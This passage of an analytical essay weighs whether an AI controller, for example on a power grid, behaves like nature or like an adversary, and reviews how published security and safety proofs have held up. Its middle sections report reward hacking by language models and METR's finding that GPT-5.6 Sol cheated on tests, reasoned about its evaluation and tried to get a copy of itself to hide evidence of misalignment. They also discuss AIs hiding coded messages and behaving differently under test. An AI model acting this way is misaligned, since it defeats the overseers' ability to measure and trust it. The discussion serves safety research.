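An optimiser can exploit a world model in much the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition that needs only two policies, π and π′. Let M(π) be how well a policy performs in the model and R(π) how well it performs in reality. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

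*M(π) > M(π′), but R(π) < R(π′)*

On the grid, π could be rapid switching and π′ gentler use of the battery. An optimiser that relies on the model will choose rapid switching, although gentler use works better in reality.

The paper proves that exploitability is very hard to avoid. If policies can change over time, any model that ranks one policy above another must either rank all policies in their true order or reverse at least one pair. Restricting the AI to a finite list of policies does not solve the problem in general. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because the policies in a reversed pair may differ only trivially, or the optimiser may never reach them. It also concerns overall performance, whereas a sound overapproximation only has to be right about safety limits. The paper also defines a looser version of exploitation and derives a planning horizon within which a model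 can avoid it, which fits the idea of issuing guarantees for an hour at a time.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model", and recent experiments show what that can look like. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that use learned world models to reach a goal. The standard planner runs for 30 rounds. In each round it samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 that the model rates best, then samples the next round's sequences around those. The researchers carried out the current plan in a simulator after each round to see whether more searching helped.

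In one task the planner had to move through a door between two rooms. It solved 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds, but only 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the results the model predicted for the plans kept improving. After 30 rounds the final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The model's own score distinguished the failed plans from the good ones about as well as chance.

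Tian and colleagues traced the failures in this task to position labels in the training data that did not match the images. The planner found these errors because plans that relied on them scored well. Nobody had planted the errors or designed the planner to look for them.

Forbidding actions outside the range in the training data cut the 52 per cent to 37 per cent, but it made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions in a misleading order. A better remedy was a small network that infers the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match. It raised success in the door task from 39 to 76 per cent, close to the 82 per cent that the planner reached with a model retrained on corrected labels. These results come from learned models in simulators, so they don't show how often a planner would exploit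 equations that grid engineers have checked.

Language models differ widely in how often they exploit shortcuts. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tasks with tools and possible shortcuts. Among the 2025 models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* points to a more informative comparison within one family. DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts 0.6 per cent of the time, and R1-Zero is the same model after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This suggests that reward-based training can increase exploitation, but it is only one pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on the task and on how much of the scoring the model can inspect.

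### Agents that act on the check

The best-documented case near the third category comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In June it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test or by using forbidden strategies. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

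| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

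A system may cheat without representing the check on it. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, which ordinary reward hacking could explain. Other observations fit the third category better. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealment is useful only if somebody might look, so these attempts suggest that the model had some representation of being checked. They don't establish that it had a lasting aim, because it could have learned concealment as a pattern from the human writing it was trained on.

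METR found the episode partly reassuring because the bad behaviour was overt and OpenAI had caught it. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

A single scoring decision can change an estimate greatly, which is worrying for anyone issuing a guarantee. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. An operator who measures how often the monitor and backup rescue the grid would face a similar problem if the controller could recognise the test runs. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that a system might detect features that occur only in tests and behave differently there.

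Their answer is to verify outputs against a world model, no matter how the developers built the AI. This is an advantage, since a plan that keeps the frequency within its limits does so whatever the AI's reasons for proposing it. But the operator still relies on tests to measure how often the world model is wrong and how well the monitor works. An AI that behaves differently during tests can make both look better than they are.

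### The case for treating AI as nature

Many researchers would resist comparing an AI system to an opponent. One reason is Pope's objection that the training process does not fight back, which some of the evidence supports. Two capable models had no exploits in the benchmark, so training does not inevitably produce reward hacking. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, some of the cheating probably comes from the set-up rather than from a settled aim.

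More powerful optimisation does not always lead to more exploitation either. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients, and so might find its errors faster, with planners that sample at random. All of them overestimated their results by nearly the same amount. The paper found no evidence that its method, which combines gradients and sampling, exploits the model more than sampling alone. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost at most 8 per cent of the problems they had solved, including two that lost none. The other seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent.

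The next argument is that most failures of deployed AI are ordinary errors. *Towards Safe World Models*, a review by Wang and colleagues, describes many that need no opponent or clever search. A sensor reading arrives late, a system remembers an obstacle that has since moved, or a correct command takes effect too slowly. After a safety device overrides the AI, the log may record the action the AI proposed instead of the one the device carried out, so the next version of the model learns something false. The stale battery figure in the STPA example was another ordinary error.

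This may well be true of today's systems, but the review doesn't count how often each kind of failure happens. It notes that studies of real systems often lack the records needed to identify the cause. A count also wouldn't show which failures matter most. If 99 of every 100 failures are late sensor readings that reduce efficiency for a few minutes, the remaining one can still matter most. Wang and colleagues also warn that a safeguard shown to withstand random corruption may not withstand an opponent who adapts.

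The argument most favourable to the grid is that a narrow controller has little room to search. A system that sets battery output, reads a few dozen measurements and keeps no memory from one hour to the next has no maintenance calendar. It could hardly represent Monday's inspection, let alone hide something from it. Dalrymple and colleagues reason similarly about their proposed proof-writing AI. It would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science, so it would know very little about the outside world.

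A narrow job gives less protection against optimisation without intent. If the controller can set the battery to one of five levels at each of the next three steps, it has 125 plans, and engineers can check every one. With 21 levels and ten steps, the job is still narrow, but there are about 17 trillion plans, too many to check. Moving through a door is also a narrow job, yet the planner in that task failed on half of the problems it had previously solved.

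Designers can deliberately narrow the search. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) steps in when a robot's usual policy gets into trouble and searches only for actions close to those the policy would take. The paper reports that this reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of model errors. A grid operator could keep the AI close to what human engineers have done before, but the AI would then save less money.

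### Limiting what the AI can choose

Ammann proposes a defence that does not require anyone to decide whether the AI behaves like nature or like an opponent. The verifier would also demand a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information. It could not, for example, hide a coded message in the details of a plan.

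An AI that chooses among *k* approved solutions can convey up to log₂ *k* bits per choice, or about 13 bits when *k* is 10,000. If it chooses again at each of the 1,000 steps in an hour, it can convey about 13,000 bits, enough for a page of text. If each step has only one approved solution, it can convey at most 1,000 bits, and only by declining repeatedly. The operator would notice, because the backup would take over each time.

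Few grid problems have only one acceptable answer, but Ammann also suggests a weaker rule that limits the entropy of the AI's choice. Entropy is roughly the average amount of information in the choice. Because it is an average, a tight limit would stop the AI from sending long messages but would still allow a rare, damaging choice. An AI that makes the same choice 999 times in 1,000 and a harmful one the other time has an entropy of only about 0.01 bits.

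A limit on the number of options is stricter, and it also helps against optimisation without intent. Suppose the AI has to choose from a menu of eight plans, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a model error. The chance that the menu contains a flawed plan is at most 0.8 per cent, so the chance that the AI picks one is no higher, however it chooses. With 10,000 plans, the same reasoning gives no useful bound. Somebody other than the AI has to draw up the menu, since an AI that writes its own could fill it with flawed plans.

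These measures mainly protect against hidden messages and against an agent that uses its freedom of choice to cause harm. They don't ensure that the world model is accurate. If the only plan that passes verification would overheat the battery, the AI will give that plan, and the proof of uniqueness will still be sound. They also don't stop an outsider from falsifying the demand figures, which would change which plan is the unique answer. Ammann also considers only systems that would be dangerous to interact with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable system might find effects that no engineer had thought to put in the model.

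### Evidence that would change the classification

A system can face more than one source of search, so reclassifying it usually means adding a threat to the list. Some findings would justify that for the grid controller:

| Finding | Source of search to add |
| --- | --- |
| Someone outside can alter a reading, a price or an update that the controller uses | Outsiders |
| Plans that the controller selects fail more often than approved plans picked at random | Optimisation without intent |
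| More search improves the predicted results but worsens the real ones | Optimisation without intent |
| The controller changes its behaviour when it receives news of an inspection, before any penalty | An agent that represents its check |
| The controller hides or alters records of its own actions | An agent that represents its check |

The comparison with random plans needs fairly little data. Suppose randomly picked plans fail once in 1,000 trials, but three of 300 selected plans fail. If selected plans were no more likely to fail than random ones, three or more failures would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The engineers would have to run these trials in a simulator, because testing bad plans on a real grid would be dangerous. The simulator must not share the world model's flaws, or plans that succeed in the model because of those flaws will also succeed in the simulator.

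Removing a threat from the list is harder, but design changes sometimes justify it. If outsiders can no longer alter any of the data the controller receives, they lose most of their opportunities. If the controller has only 125 plans and engineers have tested each of them in all the conditions it will meet, a longer search will find nothing new. A controller without the calendar, or any other sign of when inspections happen, cannot time its behaviour to avoid them.

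A clean record is much weaker evidence, at least for a capable general-purpose model. METR says it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to evade detection. Fewer faults could also mean that the models had improved. METR thinks evaluators cannot determine which has happened from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

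## What became of published security guarantees

A cipher that nobody has broken may be strong, or nobody able to break it may have tried. The same doubt applies to an AI model with a clean record. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have sought stronger evidence through provable security, which uses proofs to tie a scheme's security to a hard mathematical problem. More recently, programmers have produced machine-checked proofs about compilers and operating system kernels. Many of these guarantees are now old enough for us to see how they turned out.

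### What a security proof claims

A security proof starts by defining what an attacker may do and what counts as success. Under the usual definition for digital signatures, the attacker can obtain signatures on any messages he likes, and he succeeds if he produces a valid signature on some other message. The proof also needs a hardness assumption, for example that nobody can reverse the RSA function without knowing two secret prime numbers. It then gives a reduction, which is a method for turning any successful attacker into a program that solves the hard problem. If the assumption holds, no such program exists, so no attacker can succeed under that definition.

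Reductions often lose something on the way. Suppose the recipe has to guess in advance which of the attacker's *q* hash computations will matter, and works only if it guesses correctly. An attacker who forges a signature with probability *ε* then yields a program that solves the hard problem with probability of about *ε/q*. If no program that runs for about as long can solve the problem with probability above *δ*, then:

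*P(forgery) ≤ q × δ*

With *δ* at 2⁻⁸⁰ and *q* at 2⁶⁰, the chance of forgery is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Without the guess, it would be at most 2⁻⁸⁰. The scheme may be much stronger than the weaker bound implies, but any extra confidence must come from something other than the proof.

The full guarantee is that *if* the problem is hard and the attacker has only the powers in the definition, the chance of a break is at most *qδ*. This is a model-relative guarantee. The attacker's powers and the hardness assumption correspond to the world model, the winning condition to the safety specification, and the reduction to the verifier. Cryptographers have an easier job than people who model the weather, because they write the rules of the scheme themselves. But it is harder for them to detect when an assumption has failed. A monitor can detect a wind farm leaving its range, but it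 can't detect that someone has solved the hard problem in secret.

A reduction can also be trivial. Bernstein (2023) points out in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* that anyone can prove a scheme X is as secure as X. Somebody still has to judge which problems are hard, just as somebody has to judge whether the range for the wind farm is wide enough.

### Protocols and ciphers

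The protocol of Needham's that Lowe broke in 1995 dates from 1978. Needham designed it with Michael Schroeder, and it lets Alice and Bob identify each other in three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only he can read them.
2. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Lowe's attack starts when Alice contacts a dishonest user, Mallory. He decrypts her message and re-encrypts it for Bob, posing as Alice. Bob replies with a new number encrypted for Alice, which Mallory cannot read but can forward to her. She assumes that the number is Mallory's and returns it encrypted for him. Mallory now knows Bob's number and sends it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice. If Bob's reply had included his name, Alice would have noticed that it did not come from Mallory.

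In 1989 Burrows, Abadi and Needham published a logic for reasoning about protocols and used it to show that the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol achieved its purpose. Their logic did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants, so Lowe's attack is an exceedance. Lowe published the attack six years after their analysis and 17 years after the protocol appeared. It was more reasonable to assume honest participants in 1978, when most computer networks had few users, than on the internet of 1995.

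When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford formally proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity to the other. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the handshake in 2017 that contradicted neither result.

They used the rule for lost messages. A device installs the key after the third message and then sends the fourth. If the fourth never arrives, the access point repeats the third. An attacker can block the fourth message on purpose, and the device then installs the same key again and resets its packet counter. WPA2 combines the key with the counter to produce a keystream, the random-looking bits that hide each packet, so the device now hides a second packet with a keystream it has already used. If *k*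 is the keystream, *p₁* and *p₂* are the two packets and ⊕ marks the bits where two strings differ, the eavesdropper sees *p₁ ⊕ k* and *p₂ ⊕ k*. Combining them removes the keystream:

*(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂*

If he can guess one packet, and many packets are predictable, he can work out the other.

The attacker never learns the key or impersonates anyone, so the properties proved in 2005 still hold. The specification did not cover the harm because it included agreeing on a key but not installing it. The encryption method had a separate proof, which assumed that no counter value would repeat under the same key. The attack violated that assumption. Both proofs were correct, but neither showed that counter values would not repeat, and nobody closed this gap for 12 years. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a proof for the patched protocol that includes key installation and counters.

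The security proof for OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting changes to them, contained a mathematical error. Phillip Rogaway published the method and its proof in 2004, and OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one suitable message could forge another that the receiver would accept. Other researchers soon extended the attack to recover the contents of encrypted messages.

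OCB2 uses a component that is secure only if the surrounding method follows certain restrictions. Rogaway's proof relied on the component's security, but OCB2 broke those restrictions when it processed the last block of a message. Like the WPA2 flaw, this was a mistake at an interface, but here a single proof covered both sides and should have caught it. The error went unnoticed for 14 years even though the proof was for a public standard, which suggests that publishing a proof doesn't ensure that experts check it carefully.

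### Critics and defenders of provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, have criticised provable security since 2004 in a series of papers called "Another Look". They object to loose reductions, such as the one-in-a-million example, and to definitions that leave out what real attackers do. They also object to the word "proof", which they think encourages people to expect more than a conditional argument can establish.

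One of their examples is HMQV, a method for agreeing on keys that Hugo Krawczyk presented in 2005. An older method checked that the other side's public key was valid. Krawczyk's proof seemed to make this check unnecessary, so he left it out to save time. Within the year, Menezes found mistakes in the proof and attacks that could recover a user's long-term private key. The omitted check would have stopped those attacks, so relying on the proof had made the method less secure. A grid company could make the same mistake by buying a smaller battery because a proof seemed to permit it.

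A scheme can be secure even if its published proof is wrong. Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, in 1994. Cryptographers widely believed the proof covered attackers who could submit altered messages for decryption. Victor Shoup showed in 2001 that it did not, but he and others then found new arguments that covered OAEP when used with RSA. GCM, which protects much of the web's traffic, had a similar history. Its designers published a proof in 2004, and Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu found an invalid step in it in 2012. Their repaired proof gave a weaker security bound, and GCM remained in use.

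OAEP was also attacked in a way its security argument did not cover. In 2001 James Manger showed that an attacker could recover an encrypted message by submitting altered versions of it, if the receiver revealed which decryption step had failed. For a 1,024-bit key, the attack needed little more than 1,000 attempts. The security argument assumed that the attacker could not tell one kind of rejection from another, but real servers sent different error messages or took different amounts of time to reply.

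SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control remote computers, shows the same kind of gap. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved a variant of its encryption secure in 2002, on the assumption that the receiver gets each encrypted packet whole. Seven years later, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson took a block from someone else's packet and sent it as the start of a new one. The receiver decrypted the first few bytes, treated them as the packet's length and waited for that many bytes. The attackers sent these one at a time, and the number sent before the receiver reported an error revealed what it had decrypted. Against OpenSSH, the attack could recover 32 bits of a message with a probability of about one in 262,000.

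Defenders reply that critics look only at attacks that succeeded. Bernstein quotes an argument based on Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on an older RSA standard, in which the attacker submits altered messages and studies the replies. The argument is that a scheme with a reduction from RSA, under a security definition that lets the attacker send such messages, would have ruled out that attack and all others of its kind, including those nobody had thought of. This is an advantage over testing. Failures also lead to better definitions. After the SSH attack, Paterson and Watson wrote a definition in which the attacker delivers data a piece at a time, and proved another variant of SSH secure under it.

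Part of the argument Bernstein quotes is that design errors "usually" let attackers get around the hard problem instead of solving it. If so, reductions would prevent most of these errors. Bernstein says the evidence for "usually" consists of isolated anecdotes. He similarly criticizes a survey of failed "provably secure" schemes because it omits the failures of other schemes and the number of schemes of each type. The cases above have the same weakness, since they show how proofs fail but not how often.

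### Half of 69 submissions

Bernstein's own count covers all 69 complete proposals that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted in 2017 for encryption and signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. He checked what had happened to each by November 2023, and called a scheme broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher.

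| Group of submissions | Number | Known to be broken | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken in the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 and had only estimated how much computation it would take to break the other 13. One of the 20 was Rainbow, whose secret key an ordinary laptop could find in about 53 hours. Bernstein warns that the real failure rate could be much higher, because he counted unclear cases as unbroken.

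The first round lasted about a year and accounted for 21 of the breaks. The other 12 took up to five years, so surviving a year of public attack was useful evidence but left a one in four chance of a later break. Bernstein cites an earlier estimate that put the chance of a public break in the first year at a similar level, about one in three, based on 15 candidates from the competition that produced AES.

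NIST's selections did worse than the submissions it passed over, of which only two in 20 later failed. A random choice would do this badly less than one time in 100 if schemes failed independently, but one paper broke four related schemes at once. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed and that faster schemes may be weaker. NIST would then resemble the grid controller that picks flawed plans because they are cheap. He also suggests that NIST's approval attracted more attackers, in which case the rejected schemes may look safer only because fewer people attacked them.

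Bernstein's figures cover complete schemes and do not separate submissions that had a reduction from those that had none, so we cannot tell from them whether proofs help. They do show that even specialists often misjudge hardness. SIKE, for example, relied on the difficulty of a problem about maps between elliptic curves. In 2022, a few weeks after NIST had advanced SIKE to its fourth round, Castryck and Decru published an attack that broke a standard version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Maino and Martindale independently found a fast attack. The reduction had no error, but the problem was easier than the designers had assumed, so this was an exceedance.

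BIG QUAKE and Round2 failed for a more ordinary reason. Bellare, Davis and Günther found that both schemes derived several supposedly independent functions from one hash function without properly separating them, much as the two batteries ran the same software. An attacker could therefore recover a session's secret key almost as fast as the legitimate receiver.

### Verified software

A proof about a protocol covers a description of it, which a programmer still has to turn into code. Formal verification extends the proof to the code. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, should also catch errors like the one in OCB2.

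Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which are meant to keep several computers in agreement when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

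The bugs came from violated assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. For instance, a verified program sends its messages through an ordinary operating system and may rely on behavior that the system doesn't provide. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. If it doesn't guarantee that the system carries out a request at most once, for example, a customer whose payment request is sent twice may pay twice even though the proof is correct.

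The 16 bugs therefore include exceedances and specifications that missed the harm. They surfaced within about two years of the systems' publication. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool for testing the interfaces that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is encouraging for anyone who issues guarantees, because it means people can search the boundary of a proof systematically.

The best evidence that verified code holds up under testing comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported on Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they found more than 325 new bugs in widely used compilers. The compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof for most of its work, and they found errors in parts the proof did not cover. But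 in the verified part, even after about six years of processor time, they found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler.

This comparison is valuable because it used the same test on verified and ordinary compilers. Random programs would have given an error in a compiler's optimisation rules many chances to appear, though they are not deliberate attacks.

HACL*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, has a longer record in service. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, counts about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, a little over 1 per cent of the total. In nine years, he and his colleagues twice found mistakes in the specifications they were verifying against. Users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code, such as code that handles the order of bytes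 on different processors. Bhargavan is one of the library's developers, so this is not an independent audit, though he reports the library's faults.

### seL4 and the attacked helicopter

The seL4 project made an early attempt to prove that an entire kernel, the core of an operating system, was correct. In the original paper, Klein et al. (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved the rest. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the hardware must behave as the formal model predicts, run within its operating conditions and be free from tampering.

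The team later removed some of these assumptions. By 2013 another proof showed that the kernel's machine code matched its C code on one type of processor, so users of that processor no longer had to trust the compiler. NICTA (2013), the Australian institute where the team worked, also presented a proof that the kernel controls how information flows between programs. That proof did not cover timing leaks, and it required users to disable direct memory access, which lets devices bypass the processor.

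In January 2018, nine years after the first seL4 proof, researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack outside the proof's limits. It exploited the way many Intel processors run instructions early and then discard the results. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which a program can read by timing its own memory accesses and use to learn the contents of kernel memory. seL4 was vulnerable on affected processors, and its developers added a defence. The theorem about the C code remained true, and because the team had published its assumptions, users could quickly tell that the attack fell outside the proof.

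A defence programme tested seL4 more directly against human attackers. From 2012 to 2017 the US research agency DARPA ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which used formal methods to protect vehicles. DARPA tried the software on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. At the end of each 18-month phase, the builders gave the quadcopter's software to professional hackers. By May 2016 the hackers had not broken into anything the programme had developed, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

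Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes a later helicopter flight in which malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer from inside the aircraft. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. The designers had expected some parts to fail and relied on the kernel to isolate them from the rest. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at DEF CON to attack the quadcopter. Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reported that the kernel's protection had defeated them "comprehensively".

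Fisher concludes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that systems built with formal methods could be significantly more secure than current norms. The tests support this, and they are stronger evidence than years of uneventful use because skilled people were trying to break the systems. But most of the reports come from people involved in the programme, and a limited exercise is a weaker test than an attack by an enemy with years to prepare. The builders had also proved properties of the software, so the tests don't show what would happen if someone jammed the aircraft's radio or damaged its sensors.

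### Flaws that AI tools helped to find

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tested lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. Claude was given the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In almost 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

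It did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in the runtime, the software that runs programs written in Lean, so it affected every program that uses the same runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. The computer's largest whole number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results start again from zero. If a file makes the program request 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program write far more, which can overwrite other data. Every proof about lean-zip assumed that the runtime worked, so this was an exceedance.

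The main theorem would not have helped with either file. It guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, as long as the data take up less than a gigabyte. The theorem is true and useful, but it covers only files made by the compressor, and an attacker can make a file some other way.

Researchers have also found flaws in proof checkers. The proof assistant Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to reject invalid proofs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to discover a bug that could make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

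A second bug, fixed six days later, was more serious. Ramana Kumar had published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance and which exploited a gap in the kernel's checks. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs did not stop this attack. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

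A second checker may therefore give little protection against someone who looks for a weakness in each, as with the two screening models. An AI system rewarded for every proof that passed might also exploit such bugs.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* described another Lean bug. Lean 4.33.1 marked a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, although the genuine computer-checked proof ran to 13 million lines. Nobody who knows the subject would believe a proof that short, but a false claim about a grid would be much harder to recognise because the reader would have no famous theorem to compare it with. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a wager on whether a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year.

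A dispute about the cryptographic library libcrux shows how hard it can be to say what a proof covered. In February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in the library. Bhargavan, whose company helps develop it, replied that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software disputes this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) now lists 13 flaws, placing nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs.

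One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal, the messaging app. The four are a wrong constant, a missing calculation step, a false proof about how the library stores data, and a wrong multiplication rule assumed in other proofs. If Kobeissi is right, these are specification and proof errors, and calling the library "verified" concealed them. He does not say that AI found any of them, so the case belongs in the record of verified software rather than that of AI tools. *Verification Facade*, a later paper (Kobeissi 2026), reports that the tool that translates the library's code for verification can distort properties that matter for security. The proof would then concern a slightly different program from the one people run.

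### How often the mathematics failed, and how late

Of the eight protocols and ciphers that came with a proof or formal analysis, four had a mathematical error in it: OAEP, HMQV, OCB2 and GCM. Only the errors in HMQV and OCB2 left users open to serious attacks. Four of the eight, including OAEP again, had an exceedance, meaning that they met conditions outside those the analysis assumed. WPA2's specification did not cover the harm that occurred. These counts are not failure rates, because people rarely write about proofs that held.

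Machine checking seems to have made mathematical errors much rarer. In CompCert, HACL* and lean-zip, nearly all the known bugs were in specifications, connecting code or the underlying software. The disputed proofs in libcrux and the bugs in Lean's kernel are exceptions, so a machine-checked proof still needs a trustworthy checker. But a team with limited time would probably learn more by examining what its model assumes or leaves out than by checking the proof again.

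A guarantee can stand for years before anyone finds a serious problem with it. HMQV's flaws were found within a year, but the first serious problem with each of the other seven took between five and 14 years to appear. A review four years after each publication would have counted seven of the eight as successes. The delay partly reflects how long it took someone to look in the right place, since people found boundary errors quickly once they searched for them, both in Fonseca and colleagues' work and in the lean-zip test. AI tools may therefore shorten the wait, though a single weekend's experiment cannot show by how much.

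| Guarantee | Outcome | What happened | Time until it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needham–Schroeder, analysed in 1989 | Assumption exceeded | A participant was dishonest | 6 years |
| OAEP, 1994 | Proof wrong, later repaired; assumption exceeded | The proof covered less than people believed; receivers revealed why they rejected messages | 7 years for both |
| SSH variant, 2002 | Assumption exceeded | Attackers sent packets in pieces | 7 years |
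| OCB2, 2004 | Proof wrong | The method misused its own component | 14 years |
| GCM, 2004 | Proof wrong, later repaired | One step was invalid | 8 years |
| WPA2 handshake, 2005 | Specification missed the harm | Devices reinstalled a used key | 12 years |
| HMQV, 2005 | Proof wrong | The designer had dropped a necessary check | Under 1 year |
| SIKE, submitted in 2017 | Assumption exceeded | The hard problem was easy | 5 years |
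| CompCert's verified part | Held | Random testing found no wrong translations | None by 2011 |
| seL4, 2009 | Assumption exceeded | Processors leaked kernel memory | 9 years |
| Three distributed systems | Mostly assumption exceeded; some specifications at fault | Unverified parts behaved unexpectedly | About 2 years |
| HACMS vehicles | Held in the reported tests | Attackers took some subsystems but not the aircraft | None by 2021 |
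| HACL* | Specification wrong twice; assumption exceeded more often | Connecting code had bugs | Within 9 years |
| lean-zip, 2026 | Assumption exceeded | The runtime reserved too little memory | A weekend of testing |
| libcrux | Disputed; specification and proof errors, according to Kobeissi | Verified files contained mistakes | Known by 2026 |
| Lean's kernel | Proof checker wrong | It accepted false theorems | Known by July 2026 |

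## What became of published safety guarantees

Safety engineers usually publish a failure rate, where a cryptographer would publish a theorem. A reactor's designer accepts that a core will occasionally melt and states how often, for example once in 20,000 years of operation. Neither a single accident nor ten years without one would settle whether that figure is right, so judging the record takes statistics.

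### What a failure rate claims

A safety figure gives the rate of failure under stated conditions. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that a system gets through *t* hours without one is

*P(no failure) = exp(−λt)*

where exp is the exponential function. At one core melt in 20,000 years, a single reactor has about a 0.2 per cent chance of melting in a 40-year life, but a fleet of 400 can expect a melt every 50 years. The figure holds only if floods stay below a certain height, parts fail as often as the analyst assumed and staff follow their procedures. It is therefore a model-relative guarantee, with the analyst's fault trees as the world model.

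Engineers can try to establish a low rate by testing. Suppose a system runs for *t* hours without failing. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record one time in 20 satisfies exp(−λt) = 0.05, so the 95 per cent upper bound is

*λ = ln 20 / t ≈ 3/t*

The same rule works for flights or patients. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours, the figure in the grid guarantee, an operator would need 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years. Airliner designers aim for one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would require three billion hours without one, or about 342,000 years. A thousand test rigs running day and night would need 342 years, and strictly speaking, any change to the software would restart the count.

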